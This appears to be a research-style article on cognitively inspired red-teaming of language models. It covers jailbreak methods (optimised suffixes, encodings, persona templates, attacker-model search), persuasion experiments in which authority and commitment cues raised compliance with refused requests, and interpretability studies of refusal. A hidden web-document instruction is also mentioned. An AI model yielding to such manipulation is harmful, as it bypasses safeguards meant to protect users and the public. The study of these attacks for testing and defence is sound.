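# Cognitively Inspired Red-Teaming of Generative AI Models

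## Red-teaming and the three ways human cognition enters it

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it in a structured way to try to make it fail, so that its developers can find and fix the failure. A red-teamer testing a chatbot typically asks for something it should refuse, then rewords the request and tries again. Cognitively inspired red-teaming draws on human cognition to decide what to change or how to search. For example, people defer to experts, stick to what they have already agreed to, get curious, and remember what failed last time. It is an open question whether such tests find anything that plainer ones miss, and answering it requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse and how testers count a success.

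### How a model learns to refuse

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce text, images or other material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which in the case of language can continue almost any passage of text. Post-training then makes the base model more like an assistant. Much of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they don't.

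Models learn to refuse requests during post-training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trains this behavior. The trainers give a model a prompt on a sensitive subject, along with the company's written policy on that subject, and instruct it to consult the policy before answering. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and use a second model to filter out unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to follow the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

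In that last round, OpenAI's older method rewarded the model for refusing when it should and complying when it should, which treated every prompt as either safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues call this brittle because a model trained that way can refuse a question that states a harmful purpose, then answer the same question in neutral wording. Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the apparent intent. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays within the policy can still get a substantial one. In a controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

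Whether a model refuses a request still depends partly on how the request is worded, not only on its substance, and most red-teaming relies on this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### A loose word

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest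 AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

A military red team could challenge the plan itself, including the assumption that it was worth having. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in a finished model, with little attention to the people and institutions around it. Their criticism is fair, and it also applies to nearly all cognitively inspired work, which borrows from psychology but still tests the model rather than the people and institutions around it.

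Even in this narrower sense, people use "red-teaming" to mean different things. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, what resources the imagined attacker has, or what the testers should publish afterwards. Of the 104 papers, 20 relied on manual work, 42 combined manual work with AI tools, 14 used algorithmic search, and 28 targeted a particular component of a system, such as its handling of rare languages. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing for flaws, which Feffer and colleagues thought settled almost nothing about how to do it.

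They found that in all six exercises red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none of the developers decided against release. They thought offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI came close to "security theater".

Most work that brings human cognition into red-teaming concerns one narrow form of it, the search for jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

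### One test from start to finish

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used a harmless request to test whether principles of persuasion that work on people also work on a language model. The request was to call the user a jerk, which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, usually declined to do. One of the principles was authority, the tendency to go along with credible experts.

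The tester begins with the request and writes a test input around it. In this case, the test input opened with a remark that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model's help, and then made the request. The matched control was the same except that the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. The model responds to each input, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each response is a failure, which here means that the model delivered the insult.

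That decision is harder than it looks. One response that Meincke and colleagues quote calls the user a jerk, then immediately adds that everyone has their moments. Another offers to say the word if it would help the user, without quite saying it to them. A judge needs a rule for both cases, and judges with different rules will report different results from the same transcripts.

Models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a single response proves little. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that each prompt was sent to GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as failures by the model. It was 72% with the famous developer, 32% with the unknown man, and 19% with the bare request, which served as the control for a different principle. A tester who compared the authority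 prompt with only the bare request would have attributed an increase of 53 percentage points to authority, even though the rate was already 13 points higher with an assurance from someone with no authority.

The same procedure has a compact notation, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out. Let $P$ be the request, $\tau$ the transformation that turns it into a test input, $L$ the target model (the model under test) and $J$ the judge. The model's response is $R = L(\tau(P))$, and $J(R; P)$ is 1 if the response counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ attempts,

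$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

The judge compares the response with the original request $P$, never with the test input. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that the transformation may change a request so much on the surface that nobody could tell the intent from the transformed version. In the insult test, $n$ counts repeated attempts at one request, but in a benchmark (a fixed collection of requests for comparing methods) it more often counts different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also insist that $J$ is only a stand-in for what testers care about, which is whether the response was really objectionable. Some studies have used a judge that only checks for a particular string of words.

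### Standard adversarial prompting

Cognitively inspired methods have to prove themselves against standard adversarial prompting, meaning attacks that people designed without any theory of human thought.

The simplest method is the direct request, where $\tau$ changes nothing. If the model fails here, that suggests safety training never properly covered the subject. The direct request is also the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat.

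Optimised strings are the most technical kind of attack. A program adds a string of characters to the end of the request and keeps altering the string until a compliant reply becomes likely. It chooses the alterations using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the output. This normally requires access to the model's internals, but *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that testers can develop the string on one model and then use it on another whose internals they cannot see.

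An encoding puts the request into a form that safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher or a language with little written material online. A capable model can still understand the request, but may not refuse it as it learned to do in ordinary English.

Templates are fixed pieces of text with a slot for the request. Some assign the model a fictional persona, while others dictate the format of the answer or present the request as a programming exercise. They take almost no effort to reuse, though Xu and colleagues point out that repeated patterns are easier to detect.

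Testers can also have another model rewrite the request. This attacker model proposes a version, receives the target's response, and revises. In one method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the attacker produces several versions at a time, an evaluator model scores them, and the program discards the weak ones and generates new versions from the rest.

In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of more than 120 papers, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) treat automated attacks as search problems with three parts: a space of possible prompts, a goal that scores them, and an operation that turns one prompt into the next. They find that automated search scales well but that its results often lack variety. Strategies that people discovered by trial and error could steer it towards parts of the prompt space it would otherwise miss. This framework helps show what psychology might contribute, since an idea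 about human thought can inform more than one of these three parts.

### Where the psychology comes in

Human cognition can enter red-teaming as a hypothesis about the target, when researchers test whether a model shares a weakness known in people. The insult experiment did this, and its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), did it on a larger scale. It tested seven persuasion principles on three newer models that reason before they answer, using requests more serious than an insult. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% with the matched controls to 51.3% with the principles. One of the two largest effects came from commitment, in the form psychologists call foot-in-the-door, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

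Human cognition can also guide the design of the tester. Researchers build an attacker that works somewhat as a person would, by exploring, remembering or checking its own progress. They don't have to assume that the target resembles a person. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, includes an attacker named Morpheus that its developers describe as a "metacognitive multi-round attack agent". In people, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a student notices that an approach to a problem has stalled and tries another.

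Human testers can also supply the methods themselves. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack an Italian language model. They then labelled the techniques used in the 1,364 conversations, which averaged about three hostile prompts each. They drew on these conversations and the earlier literature to define seven families of technique, including impersonation, persuasion, cognitive overload and encoding.

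These techniques are hard to distinguish from standard prompting. Playing a character was among the earliest tricks that worked on ChatGPT-era models, and amateurs were persuading chatbots with excuses and appeals before anyone gave the practice a psychological name. Researchers still classify these techniques differently. *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of systems that monitor models for misuse, lists role-play and appeals to authority under "Cognitive & Psychological Hacking", but puts "Distract & Persuade" under semantic and structural manipulation. Xu and colleagues put a persuasion method in the same class as a famous persona template and an attack that disguises requests as computer code. Giarrusso and colleagues count very long prompts as cognitive overload, although a model that fails on them may just handle long inputs badly.

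The same difficulty arises with automated testers. Tree of Attacks with Pruning already scores its own attempts and drops the poor ones, and calling this self-monitoring would not change how the program works.

A workable test of whether a prompt is cognitively inspired is where the idea came from and whether it makes a prediction that could turn out false. The authority hypothesis predicts that compliance should fall if the famous developer is replaced with an unknown one. A persona template that researchers keep because it happened to work predicts very little beyond that it will work again. By this standard, the same prompt can be standard in one study and cognitively inspired in another, because the classification depends on the reasoning behind the prompt. This makes it hard to sort prompts themselves into two groups.

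### Four kinds of study

Observing testers shows what skilled or determined people do, including things no theorist had thought of, but it gives weaker evidence of how well their methods work in general. The Rome students attacked a single model for two hours, and their success rates apply only to those conditions. Employers also shape what professional testers look for. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports an interview with a red-teamer at a large social media platform whose team worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which limited the harms the team could assess.

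A benchmark test runs many methods under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks against 5 defences and scored the results with 4 automated judges. Such a test can show which attack succeeds more often on a given set of requests, but seldom why, because two attacks usually differ in much more than the psychological idea they use, including length, tone and number of attempts. Xu and colleagues add that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, so the rate also doesn't show how much of the range of possible failures a method covers.

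Controlled experiments give up breadth to identify causes. When the test prompt and its control differ in one feature, that feature is the most likely explanation for a difference in compliance, at least for the wording the researchers chose. Meincke and colleagues found that the size of an effect varied substantially with how they worded a principle, and they warn against using their results to rank the principles.

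A theory should explain why a model would share a human weakness at all, and a good one would predict which weaknesses carry over. So far, experimenters have offered their theories tentatively. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up social habits from human writing, where people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human feedback then strengthens those habits by rewarding agreeable answers. They also say they do not know exactly why persuasion works, and their experiments could not have shown why, because they compared prompts without varying the training.

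## Theories of why language models might share human weaknesses

Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that human writing records how people respond to social cues, that a model learns those patterns by predicting text, and that human feedback strengthens the ones that lead to saying yes. Each claim is plausible, but evidence for one does little to support the next.

### From human text to model behaviour

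A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Meincke and colleagues base their argument on this kind of prediction in a 2025 preprint. They argue that the training data contain many passages in which someone's title or credentials come just before another person complies, so mentioning credentials might make a compliant reply more probable. They argue the same for the other principles, since praise often comes before cooperation in text, and a favour before a returned favour. They call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely mimics human motivation and behaviour even though the model has no human biology or lived experience.

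The main attraction of this argument is that it needs no claim about what a model feels. However, Meincke and colleagues assume that these sequences are common in the training data and did not count them. The argument could also have explained a model that became more suspicious when praised, since people also write about distrusting flattery and ignoring experts.

Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion had effects on language models about ten times larger than those typical of social science experiments. This is puzzling, because a model that reproduced human reactions at roughly human rates should be persuaded about as easily as people are. Perhaps writing exaggerates how often people give in, or perhaps something other than imitation is involved.

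*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more general version of the argument. It suggests that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then interact with something like a character in a story. On this view, a model's response to authority depends less on how the average human would respond than on how the Assistant would, and further training could make the Assistant more deferential or more stubborn.

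### Consistency and social habits

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, start from cognitive consistency theory, which holds that people want their attitudes, thoughts and behaviour to agree, and feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when these conflict. They argue that a harmful request puts a model in a similar conflict between helping the user and following its safety rules. The model usually resolves this conflict by refusing. A jailbreak gives it another way to do so, by changing the role it is playing, making the question look purely technical or fictional, or adding outside pressure such as an emergency.

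They explain foot-in-the-door with a related idea, self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their actions. Someone who has agreed to a small request sees themselves as cooperative, and refusing the next request would contradict that.

Self-perception is easier to apply to a model than dissonance, because the model's input includes its earlier replies in the conversation, which give it a record of its own behaviour. Dissonance requires some internal tension that the model acts to reduce, and Wang and colleagues neither specify what that tension would be nor measure it. They also fit their categories to known jailbreaks, and the categories are broad enough to cover almost any jailbreak.

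Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, concentrate on the third step of the transfer argument. They claim that safety training has a side effect: because it also rewards a model for keeping a conversation coherent and emotionally appropriate, it strengthens social habits until they can outweigh refusal. They call these habits "over-optimized social priors" and write the point of failure as

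$$\pi(y_{\text{comp}} \mid C, S, x) > \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid C, S, x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a reply, $x$ is the harmful request, $C$ is the persona the model has to play, and $S$ is the social pressure on the model. The formula means that a compliant reply has become more likely than a refusal. That is true of nearly any successful jailbreak, whatever caused it, so the formula describes the failure but doesn't explain why the model complied.

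Liu and Lin claim that safety training created or strengthened the weakness. To support this, they gave GPT-4 eleven different personas and compared how each responded to pressure. Changing the persona changes the prompt but not the training, so the comparison cannot show that training had either effect.

### Gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose two ways in which safety training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their explanation of jailbreaks does not draw on psychology.

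Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[\log \pi(x)].$$

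The first term is the reward from human feedback, $r$. The second penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_0$, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary text well. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the second and third terms count. A refusal earns its reward through the first term, while the other two pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, so even safety training balances safety against other goals.

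Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more material than safety training, which leaves a model with abilities that safety training didn't cover. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in a common text encoding. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests this way, it gave unsafe answers to about a third of them, compared with 3% when they asked directly. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoded requests, so the attack rarely worked on it.

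On this view, "authority" or "commitment" is just a label for a kind of prompt that safety training covered poorly. The behaviour of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, fits this well. Role-play attacks almost never worked on it, but it also refused a harmless request that Wei and colleagues framed as role-play, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. Other attacks still worked, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test.

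In one of their controls, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 how to begin its reply. It gave unsafe answers to seven of 32 requests (22%) when told to open agreeably, and to two (6%) when told to open with a neutral greeting. This difference is suggestive but small. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the theory is indirect, because they could not inspect how the companies had trained these models.

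The psychological and non-psychological accounts overlap, though they use different terms. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of an educational or research purpose as an example of competing objectives, while Wang and colleagues list scientific purposes as a way of reducing dissonance. The conflict Wang and colleagues describe between helping and following safety rules is very close to competing objectives, with a human motive added. Safety training could also compete with the social habits that Liu and Lin describe, since a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour would also preserve a habit of deference.

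Researchers still disagree about whether the social content of a prompt matters. An appeal to an expert might work because the model has learned to defer to experts. It might also work because the prompt is unlike anything in safety training, or because it makes a helpful answer seem appropriate. In either of those cases, a prompt that doesn't mention an expert could work just as well.

### What each account predicts

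The researchers behind these accounts spelled out only some of the predictions below. The rest follow from the mechanisms they propose.

| Test | Patterns in human text (parahuman) | Cognitive consistency | Social habits strengthened by tuning | Gaps in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control without the social cue | Compliance falls | Compliance falls if the control removes the earlier agreement or the excuse | Compliance falls | Compliance may not fall, if the control is just as unusual and makes helping seem just as appropriate |
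| Same cue in unfamiliar wording | Weaker effect | Little change if the meaning is clear | Weaker effect | Stronger effect, if the model still understands |
| Larger model | Similar or stronger effect | No clear prediction | Depends on tuning more than size | Some weaknesses close and others open |
| Reasoning before answering | Effect persists | Could go either way | Effect persists | Effect shrinks if safety training also covers the reasoning |
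| No feedback tuning | Effect already present | No safety rules, so no conflict to resolve | Weak effect or none | No trained refusal to overcome |

A tester could distinguish these accounts most clearly by comparing common and rare phrasings of the same appeal to authority. If a model defers to authority because it was trained on many similar passages, the rare phrasing should work less well. If the cause is a gap in safety training, the rare phrasing should work better, as long as the model can still interpret it.

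Matched controls are harder to interpret. In the 2025 preprint, compliance with the same insult request ranged from 2% to 90% across the control prompts alone. Wording evidently can matter a great deal even without a persuasion principle, as expected under the safety-gap account. The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues is harder to explain that way, because the effect was in the predicted direction for all 21 combinations of model and principle. There is no obvious reason why gaps in three companies' safety training should match a psychologist's list of principles, unless the persuasive prompts also made a helpful answer seem more appropriate in some general way.

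Comparisons by size are difficult because larger models usually get different safety training as well. Wei and colleagues found that role-play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while complex combinations of attacks worked only on the larger model. Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than the one in their main experiment, and found that persuasion raised compliance in only about half the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already too high or too low for persuasion to make a visible difference.

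Meincke and colleagues argue that because persuasion still works on models that reason first, the susceptibility must lie below the level of explicit reasoning. However, all three models in their main study had reasoning switched on, and measuring how much difference reasoning makes would require testing the same model with it switched off. The models sometimes identified flattery as flattery in their reasoning, and people become harder to persuade once they notice the tactic.

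The most direct check on Liu and Lin's claim would be to test a model before and after feedback tuning. No one appears to have published that comparison with matched persuasion prompts. One difficulty is that a model without safety training has no trained refusal for persuasion to weaken. Factual questions avoid this problem because a base model can answer them, and researchers can check whether a social cue makes it switch to a wrong answer.

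### Evidence from inside the models

Even a perfect match between human and model behaviour would not show that the causes are the same. If both show the foot-in-the-door effect, the person may be protecting their self-image as cooperative, while the model may only be continuing a transcript in which the assistant has been saying yes. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a model which has begun to comply tends to carry on. Researchers could test these explanations in models by filling the transcript with another assistant's agreeable replies. The effect should weaken if it depends on self-perception, because the earlier replies were not the model's own, but not if the model is simply continuing the transcript.

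Researchers can also examine the internal values of open-weight models, which are public. At each token, a model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers average the hidden states over prompts that have some property, then subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The result is a direction associated with the property. They then add this direction to the model's hidden states, or remove it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

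Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used this method on three small models and found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. To check that the two differed, they asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to make the models answer yes, but they still answered no when the researchers added the refusal direction. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless instead.

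That second result fits Wang and colleagues' idea that a jailbreak can change how a model represents a question, but does not prove it, because persuasive rewriting also changes the request itself. The model may have detected less harm simply because the new text sounded less harmful.

*HARC* (2026) compares three standard attacks. While the model processed the prompt, a persona template suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Automatic rewriting by an attacker model reversed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. An attack that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both signals. The same visible failure can therefore come from at least three different internal changes.

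Researchers have studied deference to authority most closely. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note saying that a verified source endorsed a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that were originally correct. They also varied the wording for the five open-weight models, and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a verified source the most. Safety training has little to do with trivia, so a gap in it cannot easily explain this result. People would probably show the same pattern, but trusting a verified source is often reasonable, and developers may have trained models to do it.

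Kumar and Chopra then compared the source with a user who claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. They found a direction $\hat{v}$ for each kind of cue and removed it from the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points, but agreement with the wrong user by only 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other models showed the same preference.

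In these models, trusting a source and trusting a self-described expert are at least partly separate, which fits poorly with any theory that treats deference to authority as one inherited human trait. The insult experiment mixed the two, because a user reported what a famous developer had supposedly promised, so it is unclear which kind of trust it engaged. The pattern also did not hold in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, changing the authority direction had no reliable effect on behaviour.

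Authority doesn't always have a graded effect, either. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated social norm 80% to 88% of the time on average, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or an executive had ordered it. Authority has limited room to raise rates that high, but the models may simply have responded to the presence of a norm. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models do conform for social reasons, but that the factors behind this differ greatly between models. If the models had inherited this tendency from shared human text, we would expect those factors to be more similar.

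Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced how persuasion works inside a model in more detail. They gave four families of open models multiple-choice questions, along with a logical, emotional or credibility-based appeal for a wrong answer. The appeals changed the models' answers mainly by affecting a few attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. These heads copied whichever answer option they attended to without weighing the evidence, and persuasive keywords redirected their attention to the wrong option. In Llama-3, restoring only the original attention pattern of one such head raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 from restoring its whole output.

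Sun and colleagues found the same kind of pathway when they hid a plain instruction in a web document, telling the model to prefer that document as a source. The instruction and the emotional appeal both worked by redirecting the model's attention, though a person would treat the two quite differently. The study covered only wrong choices on multiple-choice tasks, not refusals, and leaves open whether the same mechanism applies to free-form answers.

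Testing the theories on jailbreaks would require combining these methods with persuasion prompts that differ only in their social cue, and tracking harmfulness and refusal inside the model. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a similar design for role-play. It holds the request fixed, varies the context around it, and intervenes on the internal states that affect refusal.

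## Controlled experiments with matched prompts

How much researchers can learn from an experiment about human-like weaknesses in models depends largely on how well they match the control prompt to the test prompt. The two prompts should differ only in the social cue.

### What a control has to hold fixed

Let $p_0$ be a model's rate of compliance with the direct request, $p_c$ its rate with the matched control, and $p_t$ its rate with the test prompt. Then

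$$p_t - p_0 = (p_t - p_c) + (p_c - p_0).$$

The first bracket measures the effect of the social cue, and the second measures the effect of everything else the researchers wrote around the request, which can be large and can be negative. In the 2025 insult experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested unity, the sense of belonging to the same group. The user complained that few people understood them, then told GPT-4o mini that it did and that it felt like family. The control kept the complaint but left out the statement about family. The model gave the requested insult in 46.5% of the test conversations, 2.1% of the controls, and 18.8% of the conversations with only the direct request. The family cue therefore raised the rate by 44 percentage points, while the complaint lowered it by 17. A tester who compared the test prompt with only the direct request would have attributed a 28-point increase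 to unity.

The control for social proof (the tendency to do what others do) shows how much the story alone can raise compliance. The control prompt said that only 8% of language models had agreed to such a request in an earlier study. If anything, that should discourage compliance, but the model complied 90.4% of the time. This control and the one for unity both said that the user didn't mind, so that permission can't explain the gap between them, but presenting the request as part of a study might. Because compliance was already about 90% in the control, social proof had little room to show an effect, and it added only five percentage points.

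Matching the length and tone may still not be enough. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 79.4% of their originally correct answers when the lines came from a panel of expert professors, and 10.3% when Hu and Qu inserted nothing and only asked for a double-check. They abandoned 66.5% when the same six lines had no speaker, so the experts accounted for only 13 points of the 69-point difference. Attributing the lines to numbered but otherwise anonymous people lowered the rate to 57.4%, and attributing them to a retrieved reference raised it to 80.4%, about the same as for the experts.

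These were factual questions, and a model may abandon an answer more easily than a refusal. Still, the result suggests that when a prompt contains an expert's assurance, its control should contain the same assurance from someone else, as the authority control in the insult experiment did.

Other recent tests have weaker controls. *Lumen-bench* (2026) adds a sentence of social pressure to requests, such as a claim that a senior manager needs something urgently, and runs them on 30 models. It uses four wordings of each kind of pressure in each of five languages, so its results are less likely to depend on one phrase. However, its baseline is the request with nothing added. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) compares research tasks with and without messages from people such as a senior co-author. It attributes any change to social framing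 because the evidence in the task stays the same. Hu and Qu's results suggest that added text may cause some of the change even without social framing. In their tests, six neutral reminders to read the question carefully, with no speaker and no answer in them, raised the rate of abandoned answers from 10.3% to 19.7%.

### The 2026 persuasion experiment

Meincke and colleagues published the largest of the persuasion experiments in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in May 2026. They asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles they wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control, and they ran every combination 500 times:

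$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000 \text{ conversations}.$$

The researchers started from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, sorted the candidates by type, and tested them all in a pilot. They then drew one of each type from those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so persuasion could either raise or lower compliance. The results therefore describe borderline requests, and the effect on requests that a model always refuses could be much smaller.

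Newer models often hedge, so the researchers graded each response as no compliance, partial compliance (some of the steps, with key details missing) or full compliance. The overall compliance rate was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with persuasion. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first figure as compliance "in some capacity", which implies that it includes partial answers. The increase of 16 percentage points could therefore consist of complete answers, partial ones or both, and these would differ a good deal in usefulness.

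The table below lists the published results by principle. The last column compares each persuasive prompt with the direct request, which was the control for commitment in Meincke and colleagues' published example.

| Principle | Matched control | With the principle | Lift over control (points) | Difference from direct request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | +10 | −12 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | +36 | +36 |
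| Liking | 19% | 26% | +7 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | +7 | −16 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | +9 | +16 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | +19 | +29 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | +22 | −2 |

The seven lifts average 15.7 points, or 12.3 without commitment. In terms of odds (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal), the pooled rates give a ratio of

$$\frac{0.513 / 0.487}{0.353 / 0.647} \approx 1.9,$$

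so the odds of compliance not quite doubled, while the probability rose by 45%. Odds ratios depend on how one pools the data. Calculating one for each principle and taking their geometric mean gives about 2.1, and leaving out commitment brings that down to 1.8. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

Compliance rose for all 21 pairs of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. If rises and falls were equally likely and the pairs were independent, the chance of 21 rises would be about one in two million. But the pairs are not independent, because all three models received prompts built on the same seven principles. Treating each principle as a single result raises the chance to one in 128, which is still fairly good evidence that the consistent rise wasn't luck.

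The size of the increase is less certain than 126,000 conversations might suggest, because the researchers wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle. Running a prompt thousands of times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but it doesn't show how well a different appeal to authority, for example, would have worked.

They also had to adapt the prompts to the models. Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they react against it and "compliance rates plummet", so the researchers made some of the cues subtler. A clumsier appeal to the same principle might have lowered compliance. The 21 rises therefore show that each principle can work on these models with suitable wording, but not that it generally does.

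In the same interview, Meincke and Shapiro said that citing a survey of people makes a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs has no effect. This would be an excellent matched control, because it changes only whose behaviour the prompt describes, but the interview gives no figures. The 2025 insult experiment is weak evidence that citing AIs does have an effect, since GPT-4o mini complied a little more often when the social proof prompt said that most other language models had agreed.

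### Errors by the judge

Another model graded all the conversations. Meincke and colleagues checked its grades against those of two human raters and report a correlation of about 0.73. According to Dolan, the check covered 70 conversations, or roughly one in 1,800.

A matched control protects against some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge recognises a real failure with probability $s$ and wrongly reports one with probability $f$. If the true failure rate is $q$, the judge reports

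$$p = s q + f(1 - q),$$

and the measured lift is $(s - f)$ times the true lift. As long as $s$ and $f$ are the same for both kinds of prompt, a poor judge makes persuasion look weaker than it is. It can't produce a lift from nothing.

The comparison would be biased if the judge graded the two kinds of conversation differently. For instance, it might grade warm, chatty replies more generously, and friendly prompts might produce more of them. The experiment had 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type, so a sample of 70 conversations cannot have included most of them. A correlation also can't reveal uniform leniency, since a judge that always graded slightly higher than the humans could still rank the responses in the same order. This kind of error seems unlikely to explain the 36-point lift for commitment, but it could account for part of the seven points for liking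 or reciprocity.

### Persuading compared with simply asking

The controls show that the social cues had an effect, but four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse than the direct request, a comparison that also matters to red-teamers. The models complied with the direct request 47% of the time, compared with 45% for unity, 35% for authority, 31% for reciprocity and 26% for liking. In each of these four cases, the scene that the researchers wrote around the request lowered compliance by more than the social cue raised it. For authority, the scene lowered compliance by 22 percentage points, and adding the expert raised it by 10.

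Social proof and scarcity beat the direct request, but the persuasion principles accounted for only part of the advantage. Social proof had a 29-point advantage over the direct request, and the control had a 10-point advantage.

This qualifies Meincke's own summary of the research in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, where he says that people can get around a model's protections "with basic persuasion techniques". That is true, but on these averages, asking plainly worked better than using flattery, a favour, a family tie or a famous name. The averages don't show whether those prompts succeeded with particular substances that a model refused to discuss when asked directly. If they did, persuasion would still have found failures that direct requests missed.

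The comparison relies on one published example of the commitment control, and the persuasive prompts differed from it in many ways. Even so, the comparison shows that a principle can pass a matched test and still be of little use as an attack.

### Commitment or imitation

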